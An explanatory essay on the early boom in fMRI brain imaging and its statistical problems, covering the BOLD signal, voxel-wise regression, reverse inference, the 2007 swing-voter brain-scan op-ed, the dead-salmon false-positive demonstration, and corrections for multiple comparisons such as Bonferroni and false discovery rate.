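# The early fMRI boom and its statistical reckoning

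## What does fMRI measure, and how does a study turn it into a brain map?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the living human brain while a person lies in a scanner, usually performing a mental task. It needs no surgery and, unlike positron emission tomography, an older method of imaging brain function, no radioactive tracer. Researchers first used it on people in the early 1990s, and by the late 2000s it dominated the imaging of brain function. Between 2008 and 2016, three critiques showed that commonly used analyses could exaggerate effects or produce false signs of brain activity. The episode is a useful precedent for interpretability, the research that tries to explain how an artificial neural network produces its outputs, because researchers in that field also search very large numbers of internal measurements for meaningful patterns.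 The errors in brain imaging were mostly statistical, and understanding them requires knowing how a study turns the scanner's signal into the familiar picture of a brain with coloured patches.

### The BOLD signal

An MRI scanner picks up a signal from hydrogen nuclei in the body. A strong magnet lines the nuclei up, a radio pulse tips them over, and as they swing back they induce a current in a coil around the head. The strength of that current depends on the local magnetic field. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, hardly disturbs the field while it holds oxygen, but once it has released the oxygen, it distorts the field and weakens the signal nearby.

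When neurons in part of the brain become more active, they use more oxygen. Small vessels nearby widen to let in more blood, which brings more oxygen than the neurons use. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the local increase in blood flow at 30–50% and the increase in oxygen use at only 10–15%. The fresh blood displaces deoxygenated blood, which raises the scanner signal, typically by less than 1% of its resting level. This is the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

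The fMRI signal is much slower than the neural events behind it, which take tens of milliseconds. According to Lindquist (2008), in *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data*, the signal starts to rise about two seconds after the neurons become active, peaks about five to eight seconds after neural activity peaks, and then falls below its starting level for roughly ten seconds. Researchers call the standard shape of this delayed rise and fall the haemodynamic response function, and the analysis depends heavily on it.

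The name BOLD comes from Ogawa, Lee and colleagues (1990), in *Brain magnetic resonance imaging with contrast dependent on blood oxygenation*. They changed the oxygen in animals' blood with anaesthetics, insulin and inhaled gases, and saw the images change. Researchers could still only guess how neural activity would affect the signal. Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer (2022), in *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?*, recall that the researchers behind one early rodent study expected active regions to look darker because they would use more oxygen. Experiments on people soon showed the opposite. According to *Functional MRI in Radiology*, two American laboratories independently made the first human observations in 1991 and published them in 1992. Ogawa, Tank and colleagues (1992), in *Intrinsic signal changes accompanying sensory stimulation*, showed volunteers a visual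 stimulus and saw the signal in the primary visual cortex rise by 5–20%. The other group used flashes of light and reported a rise of about 2%.

Those were favourable conditions, because visual stimulation strongly activates the visual cortex and the experimenters knew exactly where to look. Mental tasks usually produce much smaller signal changes. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025), forty people did calculations, and the signal in the responding areas rose by about 0.37%. A change that small is hard to distinguish from noise caused by the scanner, heartbeat, breathing and head movements, which is why fMRI depends so much on statistics.

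The BOLD signal is also only an indirect measure of neural activity. It tracks that activity well in the visual cortex. Himmelberg and colleagues describe experiments in which the human signal grew in proportion to firing rates recorded in separate studies of monkeys looking at similar images. The relationship is less certain elsewhere in the brain. Epp and colleagues found that oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the signal in about 40% of the places where the signal changed significantly.

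### From the scanner to comparable data

*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) outlines how an experiment could identify the parts of the brain involved in reading. A volunteer in the scanner switches between reading words and looking at patterns that contain no language, in a mixed order. The patterns serve as a comparison, because almost any task engages most of the brain. A reader needs the visual cortex to see the page and, if the task calls for a button press, the motor cortex to move a finger. Looking at patterns makes many of the same demands, so differences between the two conditions are more likely to come from reading itself.

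The scanner completes a three-dimensional image of the brain, called a volume, every two or three seconds. Each volume is made up of small boxes called voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. Vul and colleagues put the number at 40,000 to 500,000 voxels per volume, each covering between 1 and 125 cubic millimetres of tissue. A common grid of 64 by 64 by 30 has 122,880 voxels, though many of them lie outside the head. Ten minutes of scanning at one volume every two seconds produces 300 volumes, which gives a series of 300 numbers for each voxel. A study scans perhaps 10 to 40 people this way.

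These raw series can't be compared yet. If the volunteer's head moves even slightly, a voxel that held one piece of tissue now holds part of the neighbouring tissue, and the signal jumps for reasons unrelated to reading. Motion-correction software shifts and rotates each volume to match a reference volume as closely as possible, and researchers discard data from people who moved too much. Brains also differ in size and shape, so a second program stretches and warps each person's images onto a standard template brain. A given set of coordinates then refers to roughly the same structure in everybody, though the fit is never exact.

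The software then smooths the data by replacing the value at each voxel with a weighted average of that voxel and its surroundings. The weights fall off with distance along a bell curve, and researchers state the amount of smoothing as the width of the curve at half its height, commonly 4–12 millimetres. Smoothing cancels some of the random noise and masks errors in the template alignment. Some methods for setting statistical thresholds also assume smooth data.

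Smoothing reduces spatial precision more than its width in millimetres suggests. In *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014) calculated that after smoothing with a bell curve two voxels wide, or 6 millimetres for the usual 3-millimetre voxels, more than 90% of the value at any point comes from the neighbours. In their own high-resolution scans, smoothing made the test results look stronger but the measured responses smaller, and spread apparent activity into places where no neural response could have arisen. Smoothing also makes adjoining voxels resemble one another, so ten neighbours that all seem active provide much less evidence than ten independent voxels would. This matters for the many studies that test whole groups of voxels rather than single ones.

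### The regression at each voxel

The analysis now tests each voxel separately to see whether its signal rises and falls with the reading. To do this, the software first predicts the signal of a voxel involved in reading. It uses the experiment's timetable to place a copy of the standard haemodynamic response at every moment when words were on the screen, then adds the copies up. The result is a smooth curve that lags a few seconds behind the words. The software makes a curve for the patterns in the same way.

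Adding copies together is valid only if overlapping responses sum. Himmelberg and colleagues describe an early test of this in the visual cortex. Researchers added the response to a six-second stimulus to a copy of itself shifted by six seconds, and the total predicted the response to a twelve-second stimulus well. Very brief stimuli produced a larger response than summation predicts, so the rule is a usable approximation.

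With the two predicted curves in hand, the software fits this equation to the voxel's series:

y(t) = β₀ + β₁W(t) + β₂P(t) + γN(t) + ε(t)

- y(t) is the signal measured in the voxel at time t.
- W(t) and P(t) are the predicted curves for words and for patterns.
- β₀ is the voxel's baseline level.
- β₁ and β₂ are the weights that the software has to estimate: how strongly this voxel responds to words and how strongly to patterns.
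- N(t) stands for known nuisances, such as slow drift in the scanner or the recorded head movements, and γ for their weight.
- ε(t) is the error, meaning whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Papers usually write this as Y = Xβ + ε and call it the general linear model, where X is a table containing the predicted curves and the nuisance variables. The software uses ordinary regression to find the weights, β, that minimize the error, ε, and adjusts for the fact that the error at one moment resembles the error a moment before.

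The study computes the contrast, β₁ − β₂, which is the difference in the voxel's signal between the two conditions. A voxel in the visual cortex that responds equally to words and patterns has two large weights but a contrast near zero, while one that responds to words but not to patterns has a contrast well above zero.

Lindquist calls this approach powerful but extremely rigid. In its simplest form, it assumes the same response curve in every voxel of every person, although the real curve varies between brain regions and between people. A wrong curve can hide real responses and can also raise the rate of false positives above the rate researchers intended. Lindquist adds that in the vast majority of studies up to 2008, nobody checked whether the model fit the data.

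### The group test and the threshold

One person's contrast tells little about people in general. Studies therefore work in two stages. The first reduces each volunteer to a single contrast value per voxel, and the second runs a test on those values across the group. The usual choice is a one-sample t-test, which asks whether the average contrast differs from zero:

t = m / (s / √N)

Here m is the average contrast, s is the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary around that average, and N is the number of people. A large t means that the average is large compared with its uncertainty. If the study compares two groups, such as readers with and without dyslexia, it uses a two-sample t-test, which divides the difference between the group averages by the uncertainty in that difference.

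The software then converts t into a p-value, which is the probability that a study of this size would produce a t at least as large as the one observed by chance if words and patterns actually had the same effect on this voxel. People often misread it as the probability that the finding is wrong. Researchers pick a cutoff in advance and call the result significant when p falls below it. With a cutoff of 0.05, a single test of a voxel with no true difference still has a one-in-twenty chance of giving a significant result, which is called a false positive.

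The opposite mistake, missing a real effect, is a false negative. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Testing more people and reducing noise both raise power. A stricter cutoff reduces false positives but lowers power, so the test misses more real effects. This tradeoff is unusually severe in fMRI because a study runs its test at every voxel and so needs a much stricter cutoff than a single test would.

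To make the map, the software colours the voxels that pass the statistical test, leaves the others blank, and lays the result over a sharp anatomical scan.

### What a coloured patch means

A coloured patch marks where a test came out significant, but it does not by itself show how large the effect was. A study can report effect size as a percentage change in the signal or as Cohen's d, which is the average contrast divided by the standard deviation (m/s in the formula above). Because t = d × √N, a large t can come from a large effect or from a large number of people (N).

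In a hypothetical study of 16 people, two voxels both show an average contrast of 0.3%. The standard deviation across people is 0.3% in the first voxel and 0.6% in the second, which gives t values of 4 and 2. At a cutoff of p < 0.001, which here requires a t of about 3.7, the map colours the first voxel and leaves the second blank, although their average responses are identical. If the study scanned 64 people instead, and the averages and standard deviations stayed the same, the second voxel would also reach a t of 4 and be coloured, even though the brain's response had not changed.

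An activation map made by testing each spot against zero cannot show that a coloured spot was significantly more active than an uncoloured one, because the two were never compared. Readers rarely see this. Engel and Burton (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for fMRI Activation Maps*, showed 35 undergraduates a map of areas that responded more to faces than to a blank screen, and 83% drew the unsupported conclusion. When they repeated the survey with 17 students, clearer wording and the option of answering that one could not tell, 94% made the mistake. The figure fell to 12% only when the researchers added a second map showing which areas differed from the coloured one. The students were novices, but Engel and Burton cite earlier work that found professional neuroscientists making the same kind of unsupported comparison, less often, in published papers.

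Part of the difficulty lies in the software, which few laboratories write themselves. Most use one of three packages: SPM (Statistical Parametric Mapping), from University College London; FSL (the FMRIB Software Library), from Oxford; or AFNI (Analysis of Functional NeuroImages), from the US National Institute of Mental Health. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* reports that, of 388 papers, 52.1% used SPM, 20.4% FSL and 18.3% AFNI. *Confidence Sets for Cohen's d effect size images* points out that the three scale the raw signal differently. Their estimates are often in arbitrary units, so anyone who wants a percentage change has to convert them by a different recipe for each package, whereas a t-value needs no conversion. *Exploring fMRI Results Space* (Pauli, Bowring and colleagues, 2016) describes the packages as carrying out broadly the same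 analysis, but with many differences in how they prepare the data and build the model. Since about nine papers in ten used one of the three, a weakness in a method common to all three could affect most of the field.

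## Why did brain imaging grow so fast, and what was claimed for it?

PubMed, the main index of medical research, held fewer than 200 papers citing fMRI in 1995 and more than 6,700 in 2015, according to Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump, Is the Science of fMRI Learning from Its Mistakes?* (2016). Vul and colleagues note that fMRI research on emotion, personality and social life scarcely existed in the late 1990s. By 2009 it had its own journals, including *Social Neuroscience* and *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*, and new funding from the US National Institute of Mental Health.

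Much of this growth had practical causes. Hospitals already owned MRI scanners for diagnosis, so psychologists could book time on them. Positron emission tomography uses a radioactive tracer, which limits how often a healthy volunteer can take part, but an fMRI volunteer can come back the following week. The main analysis packages were free for academic use, and a laboratory could make a brain map without writing its own code. Steven Petersen, a veteran of the field, thought this ease was part of the trouble. In *Growing Pains for fMRI* (Miller, 2008), Petersen said that good experiments were very hard to do but "getting pictures out is really, really easy".

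The method also gained trust because it reproduced known results. The early experiments on vision and studies of finger movement found activity where the effects of brain injuries had long led neurologists to expect it. But this success was weak evidence that the method would work for jealousy or political preference, where nobody knew the right answer beforehand.

### Love, lies and potato chips

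By the mid-2000s, researchers were scanning people who were in love, telling lies, thinking about God or weighing moral dilemmas. One widely cited experiment linked two brain regions to people's scores on empathy questionnaires, and several others reported very high correlations between brain activity and personality. Newspapers liked this work. *Look Again* (Hook and Farah, 2013) cites a New York Times headline, "Watching New Love As It Sears the Brain". Scientific American recalls studies that claimed to find the brain's "oops center" or to prove that men listen with only half of their brains.

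Companies made bolder promises. Some promoted fMRI as a lie detector that would improve on the polygraph, although lawyers still disputed its use as evidence. Others sold neuromarketing, the use of brain measurements to learn what customers want. In 2007 the online magazine LabLit quoted the website of one such firm, FKF Applied Research of Washington, D.C., which offered Fortune 500 companies "never-before-available insights" gained by "looking inside consumers' minds".

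Scientific American's *MIND Reviews* describes a study commissioned by the snack maker Frito-Lay. When women looked at a shiny bag of potato chips, activity rose in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the brain. The researchers associated that region with guilt, and Frito-Lay switched to matte bags. The region also responds to pain, decision making and motivation.

### The swing voters of 2007

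On 11 November 2007, a year before the US presidential election, the New York Times printed an opinion article called "This Is Your Brain on Politics". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Researchers peer into voters' brains* lists the opinion article's seven authors: the neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni and two colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the centre's director, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, and three people from FKF. They had scanned the brains of 20 swing voters, ten men and ten women, while goggles showed them photographs of the candidates and excerpts from their speeches. The voters also rated each candidate before and after the scan.

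The authors said their results revealed impressions "on which this election may well turn". They reached these impressions by naming the region that had become active and then the feeling they associated with it. Critics soon pointed out how many other feelings would fit:

| Candidate | Active region | The authors' reading | Other states linked to the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | Anterior cingulate cortex | Mixed feelings | Pain, decision making, motivation |
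| Mitt Romney | Amygdala | Anxiety | Anger, happiness, sexual excitement, response to strong smells |
| John Edwards | Insula | Disgust | Pain, other bodily sensations, a sense of unfairness |

The large captioned brain pictures were cruder than the article's text. As *Brain Drain* (2007), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), pointed out, the text reported that the anxiety about Romney died down once voters saw him on video, and that voters who did not dislike Edwards showed signs of empathy. The pictures left out both findings.

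Three days later the newspaper published a letter of protest that Russell Poldrack, another UCLA neuroscientist, had drafted and 16 colleagues had signed. They objected mainly that nobody can infer a particular mental state, such as anxiety, from activity in a particular region, such as the amygdala. Poldrack told Miller that the article was "closer to astrology than it was to real science". Curtis Brainard reported in CJR that a *Nature* editorial then called the piece, in effect, a multimedia advertisement for FKF. Mind Hacks' *Election brain scan nonsense* (2007) lists similar earlier exercises by the team, with campaign advertisements in 2004 and Super Bowl commercials in 2006, and adds that none of them had appeared in a scientific journal.

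Iacoboni stood by the conclusions and called the criticism hypocritical, since most of the signatories drew the same kind of inference in their own papers. Poldrack agreed that they did and said the field had to confront the problem. This was the most useful exchange in the affair because it widened the criticism from one newspaper article to a common practice in the field.

Farah (2007), in *This is Your Brain on Politics*, was more patient than most critics. Farah, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, saw no sign that the team had mishandled its images and thought fMRI might one day measure political attitudes. Farah's objection was that the team had too much freedom in interpreting the results. Some findings applied only to the men, to the voters most hostile to a candidate, to the early part of the scan, or to photographs but not video. With so many ways to divide the data,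 Farah wrote, it would be hard not to find a pattern that made sense, much as people find pictures in tea leaves. Farah proposed a blind test in which the team would scan people whose attitudes everyone had agreed on in advance, then interpret the scans without knowing which person or which famous face each one came from.

The election was only a weak test of the scans. The researchers had reported that Barack Obama and John McCain left voters unengaged, and both went on to win their parties' nominations. That was embarrassing, but it does not prove the scans wrong, because 20 swing voters do not decide primaries and their feelings could have changed within months.

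### Reverse inference and Bayes' rule

Neuroscientists use the term reverse inference for the disputed step of concluding that a mental process took place because a certain brain region was active. Most fMRI experiments work in the opposite direction. For example, a researcher gives people something to read and records which regions respond. This supports a statement such as "when people read, this region is active". It does not show that people are reading whenever the region is active, just as a cloudy sky does not prove that it is raining.

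In *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?*, Poldrack and Anthony Wagner argued for using activity in well-understood regions as a marker for mental processes. Poldrack later warned about such reasoning in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), where he described an "epidemic" of it and admitted to using it too. One of his examples is a study of rats that found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when mothers suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine.

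A clouded sky does make rain more likely, and an active region can likewise make a mental process more likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change. For language (L) and activity in a region (A), it reads:

P(L | A) = P(A | L) × P(L) / [P(A | L) × P(L) + P(A | not L) × P(not L)]

- P(L | A) is the probability that the task engaged language, given that the region was active. This is what the researcher wants to know.
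- P(L) is the prior, meaning the probability of language before anyone looked at the scan.
- P(A | L) is how often the region is active when a task does involve language.
- P(A | not L) is how often it is active when the task does not.

Informal reverse inference leaves out the last quantity. If a region responds to nearly everything, researchers can learn almost nothing from its activity, even if it reliably responds to language.

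Poldrack chose a case that ought to favour the inference, because Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is perhaps the best-known language region in the brain. He searched the BrainMap database, which then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity in a 20-millimetre-wide cube centred on a point in that area.

| | Language comparisons | All other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
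| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

Activity in Broca's area was about 2.3 times as common in language comparisons as in the others (19.1% versus 8.5%). Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio, called the Bayes factor, gives the updated odds. Someone who starts with even odds that a task engages language should therefore move to odds of 2.3 to 1, a probability of 69%, after seeing Broca's area active. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 counts as weak evidence.

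Even odds are a high starting estimate, because researchers mostly use reverse inference when a region they did not expect is active. With a prior of 20%, the same activation raises the probability that language is involved only to 36%. To raise it from even odds to 95%, the region would have to be 19 times as likely to be active during language as during everything else. In the raw counts, 199 of the 365 comparisons that activated the cube (55%) did not involve language.

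The evidence also weakened as the region grew. A cube 4 millimetres wide gave a Bayes factor of 4.5, and one 40 millimetres wide gave 1.7. The region researchers usually call "Broca's area" has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so everyday claims about it probably rest on weaker evidence than Poldrack's main example.

These figures are illustrative and should not be treated as fixed values. BrainMap covered only part of the literature, and researchers may have studied some regions and tasks far more than others, which would distort the counts. Its categories were also coarse. "Language" included grammar, speech sounds and word meanings, so a region could be highly selective for one of these but appear unselective for language as a whole.

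Researchers can strengthen a reverse inference by raising the prior, for example with evidence from behaviour. Poldrack cites an fMRI study of moral dilemmas in which researchers inferred from the active regions that some dilemmas engaged emotion more than others. They also measured how long people took to answer. For dilemmas such as pushing a person off a bridge to save several others, people who approved took longer than people who refused, and for less personal dilemmas the pattern was the opposite. The researchers took the delay as a sign of emotional conflict, which gave them a reason independent of the scan to expect emotion. By contrast, when voters who rated Clinton unfavourably showed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, the swing-voter team interpreted it in a way that contradicted what the voters had reported.

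Statistical correction can't fix this error, because the conclusion about anxiety would have been weak even if the activity in the amygdala was real. Poldrack hoped that a newer method, which compares patterns of activity across many voxels, would help. Miller explains that researchers could record the patterns produced by spiders, snakes and hypodermic needles, then check whether Romney's photograph produces a similar one.

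### Do brain pictures make bad arguments convincing?

Many critics suspected that the pictures themselves made readers less skeptical. McCabe and Castel tested this on American undergraduates in *Seeing is believing* (2008). In the first of three experiments, 156 students read short, invented news articles with deliberate errors of reasoning, such as concluding that watching television improves mathematical ability because both television and arithmetic activate the temporal lobe. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar chart of the same result and one with text alone, and rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense. Students rated the articles with brain images highest.

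Brain images might simply look more complex than bar charts, so the second experiment tested them on 128 students against an equally colourful map of activity that was harder to recognise as a brain. The brain image again had the larger effect, but the difference (t = 1.85) was significant at the 0.05 level only in a one-sided test, not in the usual two-sided one. In the third experiment, McCabe and Castel gave 108 students a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", with or without a picture. Those who saw the picture agreed more strongly that brain imaging could work as a lie detector. The effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40, which McCabe and Castel described as small to medium.

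The psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested words instead of pictures in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). Participants read about a psychological phenomenon and rated an explanation of it. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* reports that good explanations gave a mechanism, bad ones only restated the finding, and half of each kind included a remark about the brain that added nothing. One group was made up of 81 novices, another of students on a neuroscience course, and the third of experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. According to the 2008 paper's abstract, reprinted in The New Atlantis, the irrelevant brain talk made explanations, especially bad ones, more satisfying to both groups of non-experts.

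Other scholars cited both results widely, often in stronger terms than the data allowed. Michael, Newman and colleagues tried to build on the picture effect but could not reproduce it (*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, 2013). They then ran ten experiments with 1,971 people, using the BBC article because it had produced the largest effect in the original study. Only one experiment found a significant difference, and in four the picture slightly lowered agreement. Pooled with the original data, the results gave an effect of 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in McCabe and Castel's data alone.

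Hook and Farah got a similar result in three experiments with 988 people. In the smallest, with 180 participants, brain images made research seem more interesting than photographs or bar charts did, but they did not make its reasoning seem more credible. In the two larger experiments, the images did not affect any rating. Farah had suggested in the 2007 commentary on the swing-voter study that brain imaging might make the study more credible to the public, and she and Hook wrote that their findings surprised them.

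The effect of words held up better than the effect of pictures. Michael and colleagues also repeated the test of bad explanations five times, with nearly 800 people in all. Across these experiments and the original, irrelevant neuroscience raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. This makes it unlikely that the picture effect vanished because the public had become wary of neuroscience. Michael and colleagues suggest that a picture may add little when the text already discusses the brain, as the BBC article did. In studies of mock jurors that Hook and Farah review, expert testimony about the brain swayed the jurors and adding a scan made no further difference, which fits this explanation.

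## How could a dead salmon show brain activity?

An fMRI map can show activity that never happened, which is a separate problem from misinterpreting activity through reverse inference. In the best-known demonstration, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon through an ordinary fMRI experiment and found apparent activity in its brain cavity and spinal cord (*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, 2010). They wanted to draw attention to the multiple comparisons problem, in which the more tests a researcher runs, the more of them pass the significance threshold by chance.

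### The fish and its task

In 2005, Craig Bennett and colleagues at Dartmouth College needed a test object to set up a scanner for a study of people. Laboratories usually use a balloon of mineral oil, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, but the team wanted something with more contrast and several distinct tissues. They tried a pumpkin and a game hen before Bennett bought a whole salmon, which has clearly separate fat, bone and muscle. They also ran the planned human experiment on the salmon, but left the data alone until 2008, when Bennett and one of his advisers, George Wolford, were preparing a talk on false positives. Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* reports that reviewers for the 2009 Human Brain Mapping conference took the resulting poster for a student prank and nearly rejected it.

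The fish was about 46 centimetres long, weighed 1.7 kilograms and, in the words of the paper, "was not alive at the time of scanning". The researchers showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest, and the scanner recorded 140 volumes in just under six minutes. (The poster describes 15 photographs and the paper 48, in 12 blocks. The poster's version fits the length of the scan better, but the discrepancy does not affect the argument.)

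The analysis followed the usual steps. The researchers corrected for motion, smoothed the data by 8 millimetres and ran a regression at each voxel in SPM. They skipped the alignment to a template because none exists for salmon. They then compared photographs with rest and coloured the voxels where p was below 0.001, if they formed a group of at least three. According to the 2009 poster by Bennett and colleagues, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant. The main group, in the brain cavity, had a volume of 81 cubic millimetres. No voxels were significant after the researchers applied either of two standard corrections for the number of voxels, even when they relaxed the corrected threshold from 0.05 to 0.25.

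A dead fish has no blood flow to respond to photographs, but the scanner's readings still fluctuate. Among thousands of voxels, a few will have a signal that happens to rise and fall in time with the photographs. Bennett expected some of these false positives. In a blog post quoted in Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), he wrote that he was astonished to find three of them side by side along the midline of the brain, where they looked like a real response. Smoothing makes such a cluster less surprising, because it spreads a chance peak into a small patch.

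### How many false positives to expect

A cutoff of p < 0.001 sounds strict. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes it as the common standard of early fMRI, and it is fifty times stricter than the 0.05 that most behavioural research uses. The trouble is the number of tests. If none of the voxels responds to the task, the expected number of false positives is the number of tests, m, times the cutoff, α:

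m × α = 130,000 × 0.001 = 130

The figure of 130,000 is Bennett and colleagues' estimate for a typical volume. About 60,000 of those voxels lie inside a human brain, which still leaves 60 false positives. The expected number for the salmon's 8,064 voxels is 8. The fish had twice as many, which is not very surprising, because false positives in smoothed data come in groups and their total varies widely from scan to scan. The researchers also left out the usual adjustment for the similarity between successive volumes, and skipping it can make noise look more significant than it is.

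The chance of getting at least one false positive is easiest to calculate if the tests are independent. Each test then avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α, all m of them avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − α)^m

With a cutoff of 0.05, ten tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, according to *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research*. With a cutoff of 0.001, the salmon's 8,064 tests have a 99.97% chance. With 130,000 tests at the same cutoff, the chance of getting no false positives is about 3 in 10^57.

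These figures are approximate because voxels are not independent. But even if smoothing reduced a whole brain to the equivalent of 5,000 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would exceed 99%.

### The familywise error rate and the Bonferroni correction

Statisticians call the chance that a whole set of tests yields at least one false positive the familywise error rate. The simplest way to hold it at 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests:

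0.05 / 130,000 ≈ 0.00000038

This works because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. If each of 130,000 tests has a 0.00000038 chance of a false positive, the chance of getting any false positives is at most 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent. For the salmon's 8,064 voxels, the cutoff is about 0.000006, so a voxel needs a t of roughly 4.5 to pass, compared with 3.15 in the uncorrected analysis.

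The Bonferroni correction is stricter than it needs to be when neighbouring voxels resemble one another, which reduces the test's power to detect real activity. Suppose the 130,000 voxels came in blocks of ten identical copies. There would be only 13,000 distinct tests, and the Bonferroni cutoff would hold the familywise error rate at 0.5% instead of the intended 5%.

For this reason Bennett and colleagues instead used Gaussian random field theory on the salmon. The software first estimates how smooth the map is. It then calculates a cutoff high enough that an equally smooth map of pure noise would have only a 5% chance of containing any peak above it. The smoother the data, the fewer separate chances there are for a false peak, so the cutoff can be lower.

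### The false discovery rate

Sometimes a researcher can live with a few mistakes. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, gave the example of screening chemicals as possible drugs. A later round of testing will weed out the false leads, so one or two do little harm, but too many would swamp that second round. The two statisticians proposed controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. If V is the number of false positives and R the number of results declared significant, the two error rates are:

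- Familywise error rate = the probability that V is at least 1.
- False discovery rate = the average value of V/R over many repetitions of the study, counting V/R as 0 when R is 0.

Their procedure takes four steps:

1. Choose the acceptable false discovery rate, q, for example 0.05.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and number them 1 to m.
3. Compare each p-value with its own limit, which is its rank times q/m.
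4. Find the highest-ranked p-value that is within its limit, and declare it and all the smaller ones significant.

Here is the procedure on six invented p-values, with q = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank × 0.05/6) | Within its limit? | Declared significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.0167 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.0250 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.0333 | Yes | Yes |
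| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0417 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.640 | 0.0500 | No | No |

The third p-value exceeds its own limit but counts as significant because the fourth is within its limit. Without correction, five of the six results would pass at 0.05. The Bonferroni cutoff, 0.05/6 = 0.0083, would keep only the first.

The limits come from an estimate of the share of accepted results that are false. If a researcher uses the fourth p-value, 0.031, as the cutoff for all six tests, chance should produce at most 6 × 0.031 = 0.186 false positives. Four results pass, so the estimated share is 0.186/4, or 4.7%. Extending the cutoff to the fifth result gives 6 × 0.045/5 = 5.4%, which is above q. The procedure accepts as many results as possible while keeping the estimate at or below q.

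Benjamini and Hochberg tried their new procedure on a trial of two treatments for heart attacks, in which the physicians had made 15 comparisons of complications and deaths without correction. Three results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, but the most important one, a reduction in deaths with p = 0.0095, did not. With the new procedure, it remained significant along with the other three.

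Suppose a map contains 1,000 significant voxels. If the researcher held the familywise error rate at 5%, there was at most a 5% chance that any of them would be false positives. With the false discovery rate held at 5% instead, about 50 may be false positives, and the researcher can't tell from the map which ones they are.

Every significant voxel in a dead fish is a false positive, so V/R is 1 if any voxel passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The average of V/R is then the probability that at least one voxel passes. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% therefore also limits the chance of any coloured voxel in the salmon to 5%.

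Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009), in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, compared the methods on an artificial image of 100 by 100 pixels. They filled it with random noise and added a signal to a central square of 2,500 pixels. The counts below are calculated from their reported rates, except for the count of uncorrected false positives, which is the number expected among the 7,500 pixels without signal.

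| Method | Signal pixels found, out of 2,500 | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, p < 0.05 | 2,000 (80%) | About 375 |
| False discovery rate of 0.05 | 1,350 (54%) | About 70 |
| Bonferroni, familywise error rate of 0.05 | 400 (16%) | 0 |

Controlling the false discovery rate works well here partly because a quarter of the image contains signal. When real effects are scarcer, the procedure makes fewer discoveries and so can allow fewer false ones, which moves its cutoff closer to Bonferroni's.

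### How many researchers skipped the correction

None of these methods was new in 2009. Statisticians had worked out corrections for positron emission tomography by 1992, and Genovese, Lazar and Nichols, in *Thresholding of statistical maps in functional neuroimaging using the false discovery rate*, had brought Benjamini and Hochberg's approach into brain imaging in 2002. All the major software packages offered at least one correction. To find out how many researchers used them, Bennett and colleagues went through the 2008 issues of five journals and one poster session at a neuroscience conference:

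| Where | Studies examined | Studies without correction |
|---|---|---|
| *NeuroImage* | 260 | 67 (26%) |
| *Cerebral Cortex* | 80 | 26 (33%) |
| *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* | 68 | 26 (38%) |
| *Human Brain Mapping* | 57 | 14 (25%) |
| *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* | 25 | 10 (40%) |
| All five journals | 490 | 143 (29%) |
| Conference posters | 42 | 33 (79%) |

Most published papers used a correction, but most posters did not. The poster figure comes from a single session and could easily be unrepresentative. The table also doesn't show a practice that Bennett and colleagues considered more insidious, in which researchers corrected only some of the contrasts in a study, depending on the results.

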